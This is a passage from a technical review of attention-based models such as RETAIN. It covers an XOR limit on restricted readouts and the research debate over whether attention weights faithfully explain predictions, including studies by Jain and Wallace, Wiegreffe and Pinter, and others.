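Processing can't create Shannon information, but it can create usable information, as decryption does. *Data Checklist* (2024) compares this to how embeddings are easier to learn from than raw word sequences. An attention summary could thus be easier for a simple readout to use than the hidden state it came from. The formula also compares the best possible readouts of one network, whereas an experiment compares two networks trained separately on limited data. A restricted model can therefore match or even beat an unrestricted one in practice without contradicting the formula.

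### Two inputs that differ

An invented example isolates the second part of the accuracy loss. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and all four pairs are equally likely. The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the inputs, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they are the same.

The model follows arrangement 4, so each input's vector and score depend only on that input. It has no position code. In this example, each input's vector is a single number, either 0 or 1. The table shows the summary when 0 and 1 get the same score, and when the exponentiated score in the softmax is nine times as large for a 1 as for a 0.

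| Inputs | Label | Summary, equal scores | Summary, 1 favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The summary determines the label in both columns. With equal scores, the label is 1 exactly when the summary is 0.5, so $I(Y;S|C)$ is zero and the summary loses no information about the label. But a linear readout's score can only rise or fall steadily as the summary goes from 0 to 1, so it cannot be high at 0.5 and low at both ends.

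Other vectors and scores don't help. If $v_0$ and $v_1$ are the two vectors, and $w_0$ and $w_1$ the exponentials of their scores, the summary of a mixed pair is

$$c = \frac{w_0 v_0 + w_1 v_1}{w_0 + w_1}$$

which lies on the straight line between $v_0$ and $v_1$, the summaries of the two "same" pairs. The readout must get at least one of the four pairs wrong, so its accuracy cannot pass 75 per cent.

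The limit on log loss takes one more step. Whichever "same" pair has the higher score, the two mixed pairs score no higher than it does. Suppose the readout handles the other "same" pair perfectly. The best it can then do is to give the remaining three pairs the same probability, 2/3, because two of them have label 1. In bits (that is, with logarithms to base 2), the loss is

$$\tfrac14\log_2 3 + \tfrac12\log_2\tfrac32 \approx 0.69$$

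This equals 0.48 in the natural-logarithm units used for log loss elsewhere. Always answering "50 per cent" gives a loss of 1 bit, so a linear readout can use at most 0.31 bits of the 1 bit in the summary.

The model approaches this floor by giving the value 1 more and more attention weight, until the summaries of the mixed pairs almost coincide with the summary of 1, 1. It then predicts whether at least one input is 1. With equal attention scores, a linear readout can still get three of the four pairs right by the same rule, but its log loss is lowest, at 1 bit, when it gives each answer a probability of 50 per cent for every pair.

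In April 2026 Karthik Viswanathan published a short proof of the two-input case in a blog post, *How many attention heads do you need to do XOR*. The post also covers models with position codes, in which the two mixed pairs can have different summaries. The line between those two summaries always crosses the line between the summaries of 0, 0 and 1, 1, so no straight boundary separates the two classes. Accuracy still cannot exceed 75 per cent, but the lower bound on log loss drops to 0.5 bits.

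Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, extended this to any number of yes-or-no inputs. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol found the main theorems, and the team checked them in the proof language Lean. A model of this kind with one attention summary and a linear readout can compute exactly the linear threshold functions, which add a fixed amount for each input and compare the total with a threshold. Logistic regression uses the same rules, so on yes-or-no inputs the strictest restricted model can draw only the boundaries that logistic regression can.

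### A nonlinear readout or context-dependent weights

The example has two escapes, and each changes what the explanation is worth.

A nonlinear readout solves it. With equal scores, the readout $4c(1-c)$ gives 0 for the "same" pairs and 1 for the mixed ones. However, the output no longer splits into a separate contribution from each input. For the pair 1, 0, changing either input alone would change the label, so no way of dividing the credit between them is better justified than another. The attention weights are 0.5 and 0.5 for all four pairs, so they can't be used to tell the two labels apart.

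The attention weights can still show which inputs a model uses. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters* (2025) studies long inputs in which only two positions determine the label. After one training step, the weights on those two positions add up to nearly 1. A person inspecting the weights would find the two positions but would still have to work out how the model combines them.

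The other way to avoid this limit is to compute the weights from the whole sequence, as a recurrent network does in arrangement 3. Ordinary attention weights are not enough, even when a powerful network sets them. Richter and Wattenhofer (2020) point out in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* that two equal inputs average to the same vector whatever their weights are. The pairs 0, 0 and 1, 1 therefore stay at the ends of the line, and every mixed pair stays between them. Allowing negative weights removes this obstacle, and RETAIN's second set of weights can be negative. *Dynamic Convolution* (2019) similarly solves XOR by using one input to reverse the effect of the other.

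Suppose that a 1 in the second place always contributes +1, while a 1 in the first place contributes +1 if the second input is 0 and −1 if it is 1. The totals for the four pairs are 0, 1, 1 and 0, as required. The explanation is still exact, since for the pair 1, 1 the contributions −1 and +1 account for the whole score. But, as always in arrangement 3, it leaves out why the weights have the values they do. In this example, it doesn't show why the first input counted against the label in the pair 1, 1 and for it in the pair 1, 0.

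Position codes allow a more extreme version. The vector could be 0 for the first position and 1 for the second, whatever the inputs are. A recurrent network could then put nearly all the weight on the second position when the inputs differ and on the first when they don't. The model would be right every time, and the contribution to a positive answer would always come from the second position, although that position's vector contains nothing about the input. The network that sets the weights would compute the answer, and the sum would only pass it on.

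Using several attention summaries, as Lin and colleagues do, also helps. If one sum favours 1s by nine to one and another favours 0s by the same factor, the mixed pairs give 0.9 in the first sum and 0.1 in the second. Subtracting the second sum from the first gives 0 for the "same" pairs and 0.8 for the mixed ones, so a linear readout works. But the number of sums needed can grow with the length of the input. Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, proved that to decide whether a string of $n$ bits has an odd number of 1s without position codes, the number of sums multiplied by the degree of a polynomial readout must be at least $n$. Twenty bits need at least twenty sums with a linear readout, or ten with a quadratic one.

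These limits apply to single-layer models. Richter and Wattenhofer trained more than 25,000 models on artificial tasks, and their standard softmax networks had two layers with four sums in each. These networks could learn the main task well, but over a narrower range of training settings than networks without the softmax constraint. In larger networks, the constraint may make training more sensitive to its settings rather than put a fixed limit on accuracy.

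### Negation, order and conditions that interact

Real data are rarely pure XOR, but some ordinary patterns contain it. "Really good" and "not bad" are favourable, while "not good" and "really bad" are unfavourable, so the effect of "not" depends on the word after it. If each word's vector and score depend only on the word and its position, a single summary with a linear readout must get at least one of these four phrases wrong.

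The summary would cause errors in far fewer than a quarter of the reviews in a real collection. The model can give "not" a negative contribution of its own, which handles "not good" correctly but fails on "not bad". The loss in accuracy then depends on how many reviews depend on phrases like "not bad", which can't be derived from a theorem.

Medical conditions can interact in the same way. Suppose a blood thinner protects patients with an irregular heartbeat but harms patients with a bleeding disorder. A sum of fixed contributions can't represent this reversal. It can represent two drugs that are each safe alone but dangerous together, because only the combination pushes the total past a threshold. A linear readout can therefore handle some interactions, but not those in which one input reverses the effect of another.

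Word order shows the difference between information that is missing from a summary and information that is present but that a readout can't use. Arrangement 4 ignores order unless it has a position code, so no readout can distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". A weighted sum doesn't fix this if each weight depends only on the word, because the weights are then the same in both sentences, though *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) offers a weighted sum as an easy remedy. With a position code, a linear readout can tell whether a particular word came first or second, but it still can't tell whether two positions match, which is the XOR problem again.

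A summary can also lose repetition. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) observes that softmax attention gives the same output for a single token as for that token repeated, because the average of identical vectors is the same vector. In arrangement 4, a patient with five identical visits would look the same as a patient with one. This would matter for predicting the next visit's diagnoses, where Choi and colleagues concluded that a disease's frequency mattered more than its timing. A plain logistic regression on code counts keeps this information. A designer can restore it in the attention model by adding one fixed extra step to every sequence, so that the visits' share of the total weight grows with their number.

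A summary can also fail because it has to serve more than one purpose. Hsu and Xu considered a model that must report both the smallest and the largest number in a list. One summary of modest size is enough for either task alone, but the weights should rise with the numbers to find the largest and fall to find the smallest. Hsu and Xu proved that with linear readouts, a single summary for both tasks needs exponentially more dimensions or numerical precision than two separate ones. A hospital model that has to report both the lowest and the highest blood pressure would face a similar conflict.

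### Attention in several rounds

Tutek and Šnajder (2018), in *Iterative Recursive Attention Model for Interpretable Sequence Classification*, tried to recover interactions while giving the readout only one summary. They were concerned with sentences that have negations or contrasting clauses, where ordinary attention highlights only the words that agree with the final answer. They wanted the model to build its answer in steps a person could follow.

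A bidirectional LSTM first produces a hidden state $h_i$ for each word. The model takes a vector from the end of the LSTM's pass as its first query, $q^{(1)}$. Each round $t$ then works as follows.

1. The model compares the query with every available vector and turns the scores into attention weights: $a^{(t)} = \text{softmax}(q^{(t)} W H)$, where $H$ holds the vectors and $W$ is a trained table of numbers.
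2. It forms the weighted sum $\hat s^{(t)} = \sum_i a_i^{(t)} h_i$.
3. A highway network, which is a layer with gates, passes some of this sum on unchanged and transforms the rest nonlinearly. The result is the round's summary, $s^{(t)}$.
4. The model adds $s^{(t)}$ to $H$, so later rounds can give weight to it as well as to the words.
5. A gated recurrent unit uses $s^{(t)}$ to update the query.

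The classifier receives only the last summary. The nonlinear step is essential because without it, each new summary would be a weighted sum of vectors the model already had.

In the two-input example, the first round could compute $c$ and the highway network could turn it into something like $4c(1-c)$. A second round could put all its weight on that result, and a linear classifier would then be enough. The rounds thus spread a nonlinear readout over several steps, with the weights visible at each one. Tutek and Šnajder's classifier is also nonlinear, and their hidden states already mix information from different words, so their model has several places where it could handle a negation.

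Nothing in ordinary training makes the rounds differ. In one example without any further constraint, all three rounds put their weight on the same word and none on the earlier summaries. Tutek and Šnajder therefore added a penalty on repeated attention:

$$L_{attn} = \frac{\gamma}{2T}\sum_{i\neq j}\,[AA^\top]_{ij}$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, row $t$ of $A$ holds the weights from round $t$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. Each term multiplies the weights from two rounds position by position and adds the products. If two rounds both have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on the same three words, the sum is 0.54. If the rounds put weight on no word in common, the sum is 0.

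Tutek and Šnajder acknowledge that the penalty has a loophole. The model can take all the information it uses from the words in the first round, then put all its weight on the first summary in the second round and on the second summary in the third. This passes the first summary along without refining it. The penalty is still zero, because a summary has no weight in the rounds before it exists and the weights from different rounds therefore never overlap.

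In sentences with a single sentiment, most of the weight in the later rounds went to earlier summaries, which is reasonable when one step is enough. In a sentence with a negation, the first round attended to every word except the negating one, and the second combined that word with the first result. In a contrasting sentence, the first round picked out positive words and the second brought in "tortured" and "unsettling". These are a few chosen examples. Tutek and Šnajder interpret the weights as showing that the second round flips the sentiment, but they did not change the weights or the summaries to see whether the prediction changed too.

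The model was tested on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), using either two or five sentiment classes, and from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb).

| Test | Model with three rounds, accuracy | Best model listed, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SST, two classes | 90.1 | 91.8 |
| SST-5, five classes | 53.7 | 54.7 |
| IMDb | 91.2 | 94.1 |

The models in the table differ in too many other ways to show that the restriction caused the gaps of 1.0 to 2.9 percentage points. Tutek and Šnajder used no transfer learning beyond pretrained word vectors, unlike the competing models, and they cut the IMDb texts off at 200 tokens. The competing models also had different architectures. Any of these differences could account for a point or two.

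A simplified version of the model scored 88.7 on the two-class test, against 90.1 for the full version. The two versions differ in the encoder, which turns words into hidden states and the first query. Both give the classifier only the last summary, so the gap between their scores does not measure the effect of the restriction either. Removing just the character-level word features from the full version lowered its accuracy to 89.3, a drop almost half as large as the gap between the full version and the best model in the table.

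A fair test would train the same encoder twice, giving the classifier the last summary in one run and the last hidden state in the other. Tutek and Šnajder built the second model as a baseline for their simplified version, using the same type of classifier on the LSTM's final state, but they don't report its score in their text or tables.

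## The case that the attention summary does not explain the prediction

Even if a restricted model loses no accuracy, the restriction is useful only if it helps people understand the model's predictions. Critics think it helps much less than a display of attention weights suggests. Some changed the weights of trained models and found that the predictions barely moved. Others showed that the weights can encode the answer, or argued that a contribution explains little when an opaque network computed its weight. Most of the experiments used weighted sums of hidden states (arrangement 2), so their results do not automatically apply to models such as RETAIN, which add up separate inputs.

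### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested two conditions that should hold if attention weights are faithful explanations. The weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and putting the weight on different words should change the same model's prediction.

They trained bidirectional LSTMs with attention and a simple readout on twelve tasks. Seven were two-way text classifications, such as whether a film review is favourable or whether a hospital discharge summary belongs to a patient with diabetes. The other five were answering questions about a text or judging whether one sentence follows from another. For comparison, they replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, a model close to arrangement 4.

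They measured a word's importance by the gradient, which gives the effect of a very small change to the word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. They also measured it by deleting the word and seeing how far the prediction moved. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. A value of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70 per cent of the pairs.

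With the LSTM, the average agreement between weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the task and class. When the model processed each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. Part of this increase is built in, because when a word's vector depends only on the word, its gradient is its attention weight multiplied by a factor for that word, so large weights tend to come with large gradients. But agreement between the weights and the deletion test, which lets the weights readjust, was also higher in the simpler model, by about 0.375 on average. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM lowers agreement because its hidden states mix information from different words.

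To see whether different weights would change the prediction, they kept a trained model's hidden states fixed and shuffled its weights among the words 100 times. The typical change was often small, even when one word had originally had most of the weight. They then searched for weights $\tilde\alpha$ as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost unchanged:

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \text{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\hat y(\tilde\alpha)-\hat y(\alpha)|\le\varepsilon$$

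JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when the two sets fall on entirely different words. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. The search often found weights whose JSD from the originals was close to the maximum. In one unfavourable film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" in "what a waste of time", and the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being favourable. Weights that highlighted "was" instead gave the same probability.

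The arithmetic makes such alternatives easy to find. With a linear readout, the score for a yes-or-no question is

$$s=b+\sum_t \alpha_t s_t,\qquad s_t=w^\top h_t$$

so the weights only average the separate scores $s_t$. An IMDb review has 179 words on average. Its 179 weights must add up to one and give the same $s$, which leaves 177 directions in which they can vary. If the LSTM has spread its verdict over all the hidden states, the $s_t$ are nearly equal and almost any weights will do. The tolerance is also generous when the model is confident. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to a score of −4.6, and any weights that bring the score below −3.9 stay within 0.01 of it.

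The exception was when the model predicted that a patient had diabetes. Moving the weights then changed the prediction a lot, and the search found only alternative weights that were fairly similar to the original ones. Jain and Wallace think that a few words in these patients' summaries are almost conclusive, so moving weight away from them removes the evidence. They also grant that gradients are not a ground truth for importance, that unimportant words add noise to τ, and that the model's own scoring function might be unlikely to produce the weights their search found.

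Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the tests on doctors' notes. The models predicted readmission, death within a year and 25 common conditions for intensive-care patients, as well as complications after hip or knee surgery. Agreement between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.24 to 0.49 for the LSTMs and from 0.55 to 0.89 for the simpler models, and most predictions again changed little under very different attention weights.

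They also replaced the learned weights with weights based on a logistic regression on word counts, which favored words with large positive or negative coefficients. Swapping these into the trained LSTMs changed the AUC by between −0.05 and +0.02. LSTMs that used them from the start of training had AUCs within 0.03 of the originals. The two sets of weights could differ considerably, so a doctor could have seen a heat map of either set beside much the same prediction.

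### Erasing the inputs with the largest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the weaker claim that the weights show which hidden states matter to the readout. They ignored how those states relate to the words. Their test sets some weights to zero, rescales the others to add up to one and runs the readout again. For the patient whose three visits have weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 and separate scores of 4, −1 and −1, the weighted total is −0.5 and the predicted answer is no. Erasing the second visit leaves weights of 1/3 and 2/3, which raises the total to 0.67 and changes the answer to yes. Erasing the third visit instead raises the total only to −0.375, so the answer stays no.

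The models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics, and reviews from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp into five or ten ratings. The main models computed a vector for each sentence and then an attention summary of the sentences. Erasing the sentence with the largest weight changed between 9 and 14 per cent of the decisions, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for a random sentence, so the weights carry some information about importance. But at least 85 per cent of the decisions stayed the same without the top sentence, even though the models typically had ten or fewer sentences to work with.

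Redundancy could explain this. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough for the decision. Serrano and Smith therefore erased items one after another, starting with the largest weight, until the decision changed. They compared this with erasing items in order of the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In ten of the 16 models whose encoders mix information between items, the gradient order needed fewer erasures for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, the gradient order needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the weight order did.

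The comparison somewhat disadvantages attention. A gradient shows whether an item supports or opposes the decision, but an attention weight has no sign. Erasing an item that opposes the decision only makes the decision firmer. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that someone could define importance as influence towards any answer, but they did not test that definition.

The results depended heavily on the encoder. When a single attention layer covered all the words of a document, models with recurrent encoders often kept their decision until the test had erased a large share of the words. Models whose encoders mixed only a few neighbouring words changed their decisions much sooner, and models with no encoder changed theirs sooner still. Without an encoder, the weights ranked the words about as well as the gradients did, or better. Jain and Wallace found the same pattern with other tests. This pattern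 is a good reason to restrict the vectors in the sum as well as the readout, as arrangements 3 and 4 do.

### The reply: test the whole model

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) accepts that attention weights correlate poorly with other measures of importance, but rejects the argument that they fail to explain a prediction because different weights can produce nearly the same one. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the model's scoring function and searched for new ones separately for each text, so they did not show that a trained model could produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that a prediction can have several explanations, so finding a second one does not make the first false.

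They first checked which datasets could test attention at all by giving every hidden state the same fixed weight and training the rest of the model as usual. If this model does as well as one with learned weights, the learned weights contributed little to accuracy, and it is unsurprising that changing them has little effect.

They then trained adversaries. An adversary is a complete second model that learns to imitate the first model's predictions while using different weights. With $a$ for the adversary and $b$ for the original model, training minimises

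$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

TVD measures the difference between the predictions, KL measures the difference between the weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards a difference in the weights. The adversary needs one scoring function that works for all texts, which is much harder than finding new weights for each text separately.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases the model finds. A perfect score is 1. The table lists the best adversaries whose weights differed from the original model's by an average JSD of at least 0.4.

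| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights | Adversary | Adversary's JSD from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.409 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.481 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.405 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.514 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | not tested | not tested |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | not tested | not tested |

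Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded the two news datasets because equal weights lowered the scores on them so little. They kept SST as a borderline case, although its drop of 0.009 is hardly larger than the 0.008 for 20 Newsgroups.

The original objection partly holds under the stricter test. All four adversaries predict about as well as the ordinary models, though their scores are slightly inflated because they were chosen by test score. On IMDb, an adversary with a JSD of 0.615, close to the maximum, still had an F1 of 0.905. On diabetes, raising the JSD to 0.646 lowered F1 to 0.690, which is worse than with equal weights. Learned attention was thus easy to replace on IMDb but not on diabetes, where it helped most.

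Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained models that differed only in their random starting points. The models' attention weights were similar on SST but varied widely for patients without diabetes, so finding very different weights for those patients is weaker evidence against attention. But this variation also means that retraining the model can change a patient's heat map. Each heat map might still be faithful to its own model, since two models can reach the same answer in different ways.

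Their best evidence in favour of attention comes from a simple network that processes each word separately. They trained and tested it with attention weights taken from another model.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
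| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the ordinary LSTM's weights worked better than the weights the simple network learned. The adversary's weights were much worse than equal weights on SST and IMDb. Ordinary training therefore seems to direct attention to words informative about the task.

However, those words may not have driven the LSTM's own prediction. The IMDb adversary predicted as well as the ordinary LSTM while putting its attention weight on words that were of little use to the simple network. Its hidden states at those words must have held information from elsewhere in the review. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can still provide plausible explanations, but that their results should give pause to anyone who wants the one faithful account of a prediction.

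### When the weights carry the answer

Another possible reason the LSTM's weights helped the simple network is that the LSTM, having processed the whole text, encoded its verdict in them, and the readout recovered it. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, call this a combinatorial shortcut. In their extreme example, a model highlights the first word of every favourable text and the last word of every unfavourable one, whatever those words are. The two-input example with position codes worked the same way.

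To show that training can produce such shortcuts, they added four meaningless tokens, A, B, C and D, to every IMDb review. The attention layer could give weight only to these tokens and the first five words of the review, but the network that set the weights received the whole review. They kept the word vectors fixed so that training could not alter what the tokens meant. One version of the model added up the weighted vectors, as in arrangement 3. Another passed them through another network that could use their positions. The table gives the percentage of attention weight on each token, averaged over ten training runs.

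| After weighting | Reviews | A | B | C | D | All four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | Favourable | 68.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 68.3 |
| Simple sum | Unfavourable | 0.1 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 18.5 | 93.5 |
| Further network | Favourable | 16.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 17.0 |
| Further network | Unfavourable | 1.3 | 20.2 | 50.4 | 13.3 | 85.2 |

Every review contained all four tokens, so their weights, but not their presence, could help separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. In the simple sum, a large weight on A meant a favourable review, and a large weight on the others meant an unfavourable one. Bai and colleagues suggest that this code was the same across runs because A's word vector happens to be slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", while the other three are slightly closer to "bad".

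If a linear readout followed the simple sum, A would get a large positive contribution in favourable reviews. That contribution would be calculated correctly, but a person would learn nothing about the review from it.

The set-up encouraged the shortcut, because the first five words of a review reveal little, which left the model few other ways to pass on what it had learned from the rest. A model that can give weight to every word has less need for meaningless ones. The figures also come from the training data. Still, such heavy reliance on these tokens was avoidable, since two changes to the training method cut their share to 21 per cent or less.

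RETAIN's structure also allows such shortcuts. A code that appears in nearly every record, such as one for a routine check-up, could serve as token A. Bai and colleagues did not test RETAIN, so it is unclear how often this happens.

### Exact contributions from an unexplained network

Shortcuts are one case of a broader problem that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) described in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. They start from ordinary linear regression, which multiplies each input $x_i$ by a fixed coefficient $\theta_i$ and adds the results. People can interpret it because each input is something observed, each coefficient gives its input a positive or negative effect, and the effects simply add up. Now let a deep network choose new coefficients for every case:

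$$f(x)=\sum_i \theta_i(x)\,x_i$$

Without further limits on the coefficients, they write, this model is nearly as powerful as any deep network and "surely no more interpretable", even though it still looks linear.

A short construction shows why. Take any black-box model $F$, and choose the coefficients

$$\theta_i(x)=\frac{F(x)\,x_i}{\sum_k x_k^2}$$

Multiplying each coefficient by $x_i$ and adding the results gives exactly $F(x)$, as long as at least one input is nonzero. For a patient with $n$ medical codes, each recorded as 1, every code contributes $F(x)/n$. An irregular heartbeat and a skin disorder get equal credit, however differently $F$ treats them, so the contributions give no information beyond the score.

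RETAIN's contributions have the same general form. The coefficient of code $k$ at visit $j$ is $\alpha_j w^\top(\beta_j\odot E_k)$, and recurrent networks compute both $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$. These coefficients are more constrained than $\theta$, because $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ have limited ranges and all the codes at a visit share them. But RETAIN can still attribute to one input an effect that another input determined.

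Suppose every patient has a routine blood-pressure check at the first visit, coded as the vector (4, 0). At the second visit, the doctor records either kidney disease, coded (0, 1), or a sprained ankle, coded (0, −1). Both visits have $\alpha = 0.5$, and the readout has $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = -1.5$. RETAIN processes the latest visit first, so $\beta_1$ can depend on the second visit. Let $\beta_1$ be (0.5, 0) for patients with kidney disease and (0, 0) for patients with a sprained ankle.

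| Second visit | Contribution of the blood-pressure check | Contribution of the second visit | Score | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprained ankle | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 18% |
| Kidney disease | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 38% |

Kidney disease doubles the predicted risk, yet a doctor who inspects the contributions would conclude that the disease had no effect and that the whole increase came from a check every patient had. She could find the disease's effect by changing the diagnosis and running the model again, but she could do that with any black-box model.

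Training could instead give kidney disease a vector with a direct effect on the score, and the contributions would then be sensible. But ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, and both solutions are equally accurate. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore require similar inputs to have similar coefficients, and they add a stability penalty to training for this purpose. The penalty is meant to prevent jumps like the one in the example, where changing one code at the second visit moves the coefficient of a different code from 0 to 1.

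Language models provide a real case of misplaced credit. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that the researchers' team at the AI company Anthropic had used to trace how parts of a prompt affect the answer. The method treats the attention weights as fixed, so that the effects can be added together. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from 2024, a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The trace showed that the answer "B" came from the letter B in the prompt, but not why the model chose that letter over A or C. They report that for many prompts this missing information made the traces useless.

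The researchers then analysed the attention scores. Each score is computed from a vector at the current position and one at another position, so it can be split into interactions between features that people can often name. The relevant parts of the model gave more weight to the answer option that carried a "correct answer" feature. Suppressing this feature at option B and adding it at another option changed the answer. Researchers can therefore explain attention weights too, but only with the kind of post-hoc analysis that a restricted model was supposed to make unnecessary.

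### How far the output determines the weights

Alternative attention weights can give exactly the same attention summary, not just a similar prediction. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) studies this in transformers, which are networks built from many attention layers. The paper calls attention weights identifiable if the output of the attention computation determines them uniquely.

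If the weights are a row vector $a$ and the vectors are the rows of a matrix $T$, the summary is $aT$. Adding $\tilde a$ to the weights leaves the summary unchanged if $\tilde a T=0$, and the new weights still add up to one if the entries of $\tilde a$ add up to zero. For $n$ steps and vectors with $d$ entries, these conditions are $d+1$ equations in $n$ unknowns, which have nonzero solutions if $n>d+1$. Softmax weights are all positive, so they stay positive if $\tilde a$ is small enough.

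The three-visit patient, with vectors (2, 0), (1, 3) and (0, 1), has too few visits for two different sets of weights to give the same summary. A fourth visit with the vector (1, 0.5), halfway between the first and the third, makes this possible. Weights of 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2 give the summary (1, 2), and so do weights of 0.19, 0.6, 0.19 and 0.02. Any readout therefore gives the same output for both. With the readout from the original example, the score is 0 both times, but the fourth visit contributes 0.3 with the first set of weights and 0.03 with the second. So even when the contributions are exact, other contributions are consistent with the same output.

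Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the attention weights that cannot affect the output, and call the remainder effective attention. They tested it on BERT, a language model from 2018 whose attention vectors have 64 entries. Raw and effective attention were identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and grew less alike as texts got longer than that. In BERT's middle layers, much of the raw attention goes to a marker that separates sentences, but this concentration disappears from effective attention. A heat map of the raw weights would have highlighted the marker even though that attention had no effect on the output of those layers.

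Effective attention is harder to read than ordinary attention because its weights can be negative or greater than 1, as *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) notes. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) propose a version whose weights always add up to 1. They also claim to prove that these weights are never negative, but they can be. For ordinary weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 on the values 1, 0 and −1, their method gives about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15.

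Another response is to limit which alternative weights count. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) accepts alternative weights only if the model's own scoring step could have produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter set a similar requirement for their adversarial models.

*The Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (October 2026) goes further, proving that, for almost all parameter settings, the function that a deep attention network computes determines the matrices behind its attention scores. An adversary that copied such a network exactly, on every input, would generally need the same scoring rule. The theorem concerns the whole function, so the output for one patient can still be consistent with many different weights. It also does not cover the LSTM adversaries, which matched the original models only approximately.

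### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use attention weights as explanations but disagree about them. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) repeats the argument that a prediction can have more than one explanation, then tests its highlighted sentences by deleting them to see whether the prediction changes. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025) describes a consensus that attention maps provide at least one explanation of how a model works. "Consensus" is too strong, since *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) considers raw weights unreliable as causal explanations, though it notes that people still widely use them to debug models.

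The evidence also now extends beyond small classifiers. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that most of the early studies used classifiers. It tests language models by moving 16 to 24 per cent of their attention and checking whether their behaviour changes as predicted. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a wider shift from looking at attention patterns to changing parts of the model.

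Attention weights and contributions can differ, as in the three-visit example, and *Warranted Attention* (2026) draws the same distinction. But weights and contributions are often related closely enough to be useful. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trained a simple model to predict, from a language model's attention weights, how deleting part of the input would change the output. The simple model performed about as well as a method that needs far more computation and makes separate deletions for every example. However, it had to learn from real deletions first, and it misses effects that depend on several inputs together.

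Newer work tries to explain the weights themselves. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the comparison behind each attention score into components that people can interpret, to find out why a model attends to a particular token. The corresponding task for RETAIN would be to explain the two recurrent networks that set its weights.

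## How much accuracy is lost in practice

In theory the restriction can reduce accuracy greatly or not at all, so the loss has to be measured. Few researchers have run the fair test, which changes only what the readout receives. Most compare a restricted model with models that also differ in size, inputs or training.

### Changing only the readout

Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020), in *Why and when should you pool?*, came closest to a fair test. They trained a bidirectional LSTM to classify texts of more than 100 words, using the same layer sizes and settings throughout and five random starting points. In one version the readout received the LSTM's two final states, and in another it received an attention summary of all the hidden states (arrangement 2).

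The restricted version did better. Trained on 10,000 IMDb film reviews, it classified 89.0 per cent of the test reviews correctly, against 86.6 per cent for the version with final states. With 1,000 reviews, the scores were 75.7 and 64.7 per cent. When sorting Yahoo answers into ten topics, it led by 1.6 and 9 percentage points.

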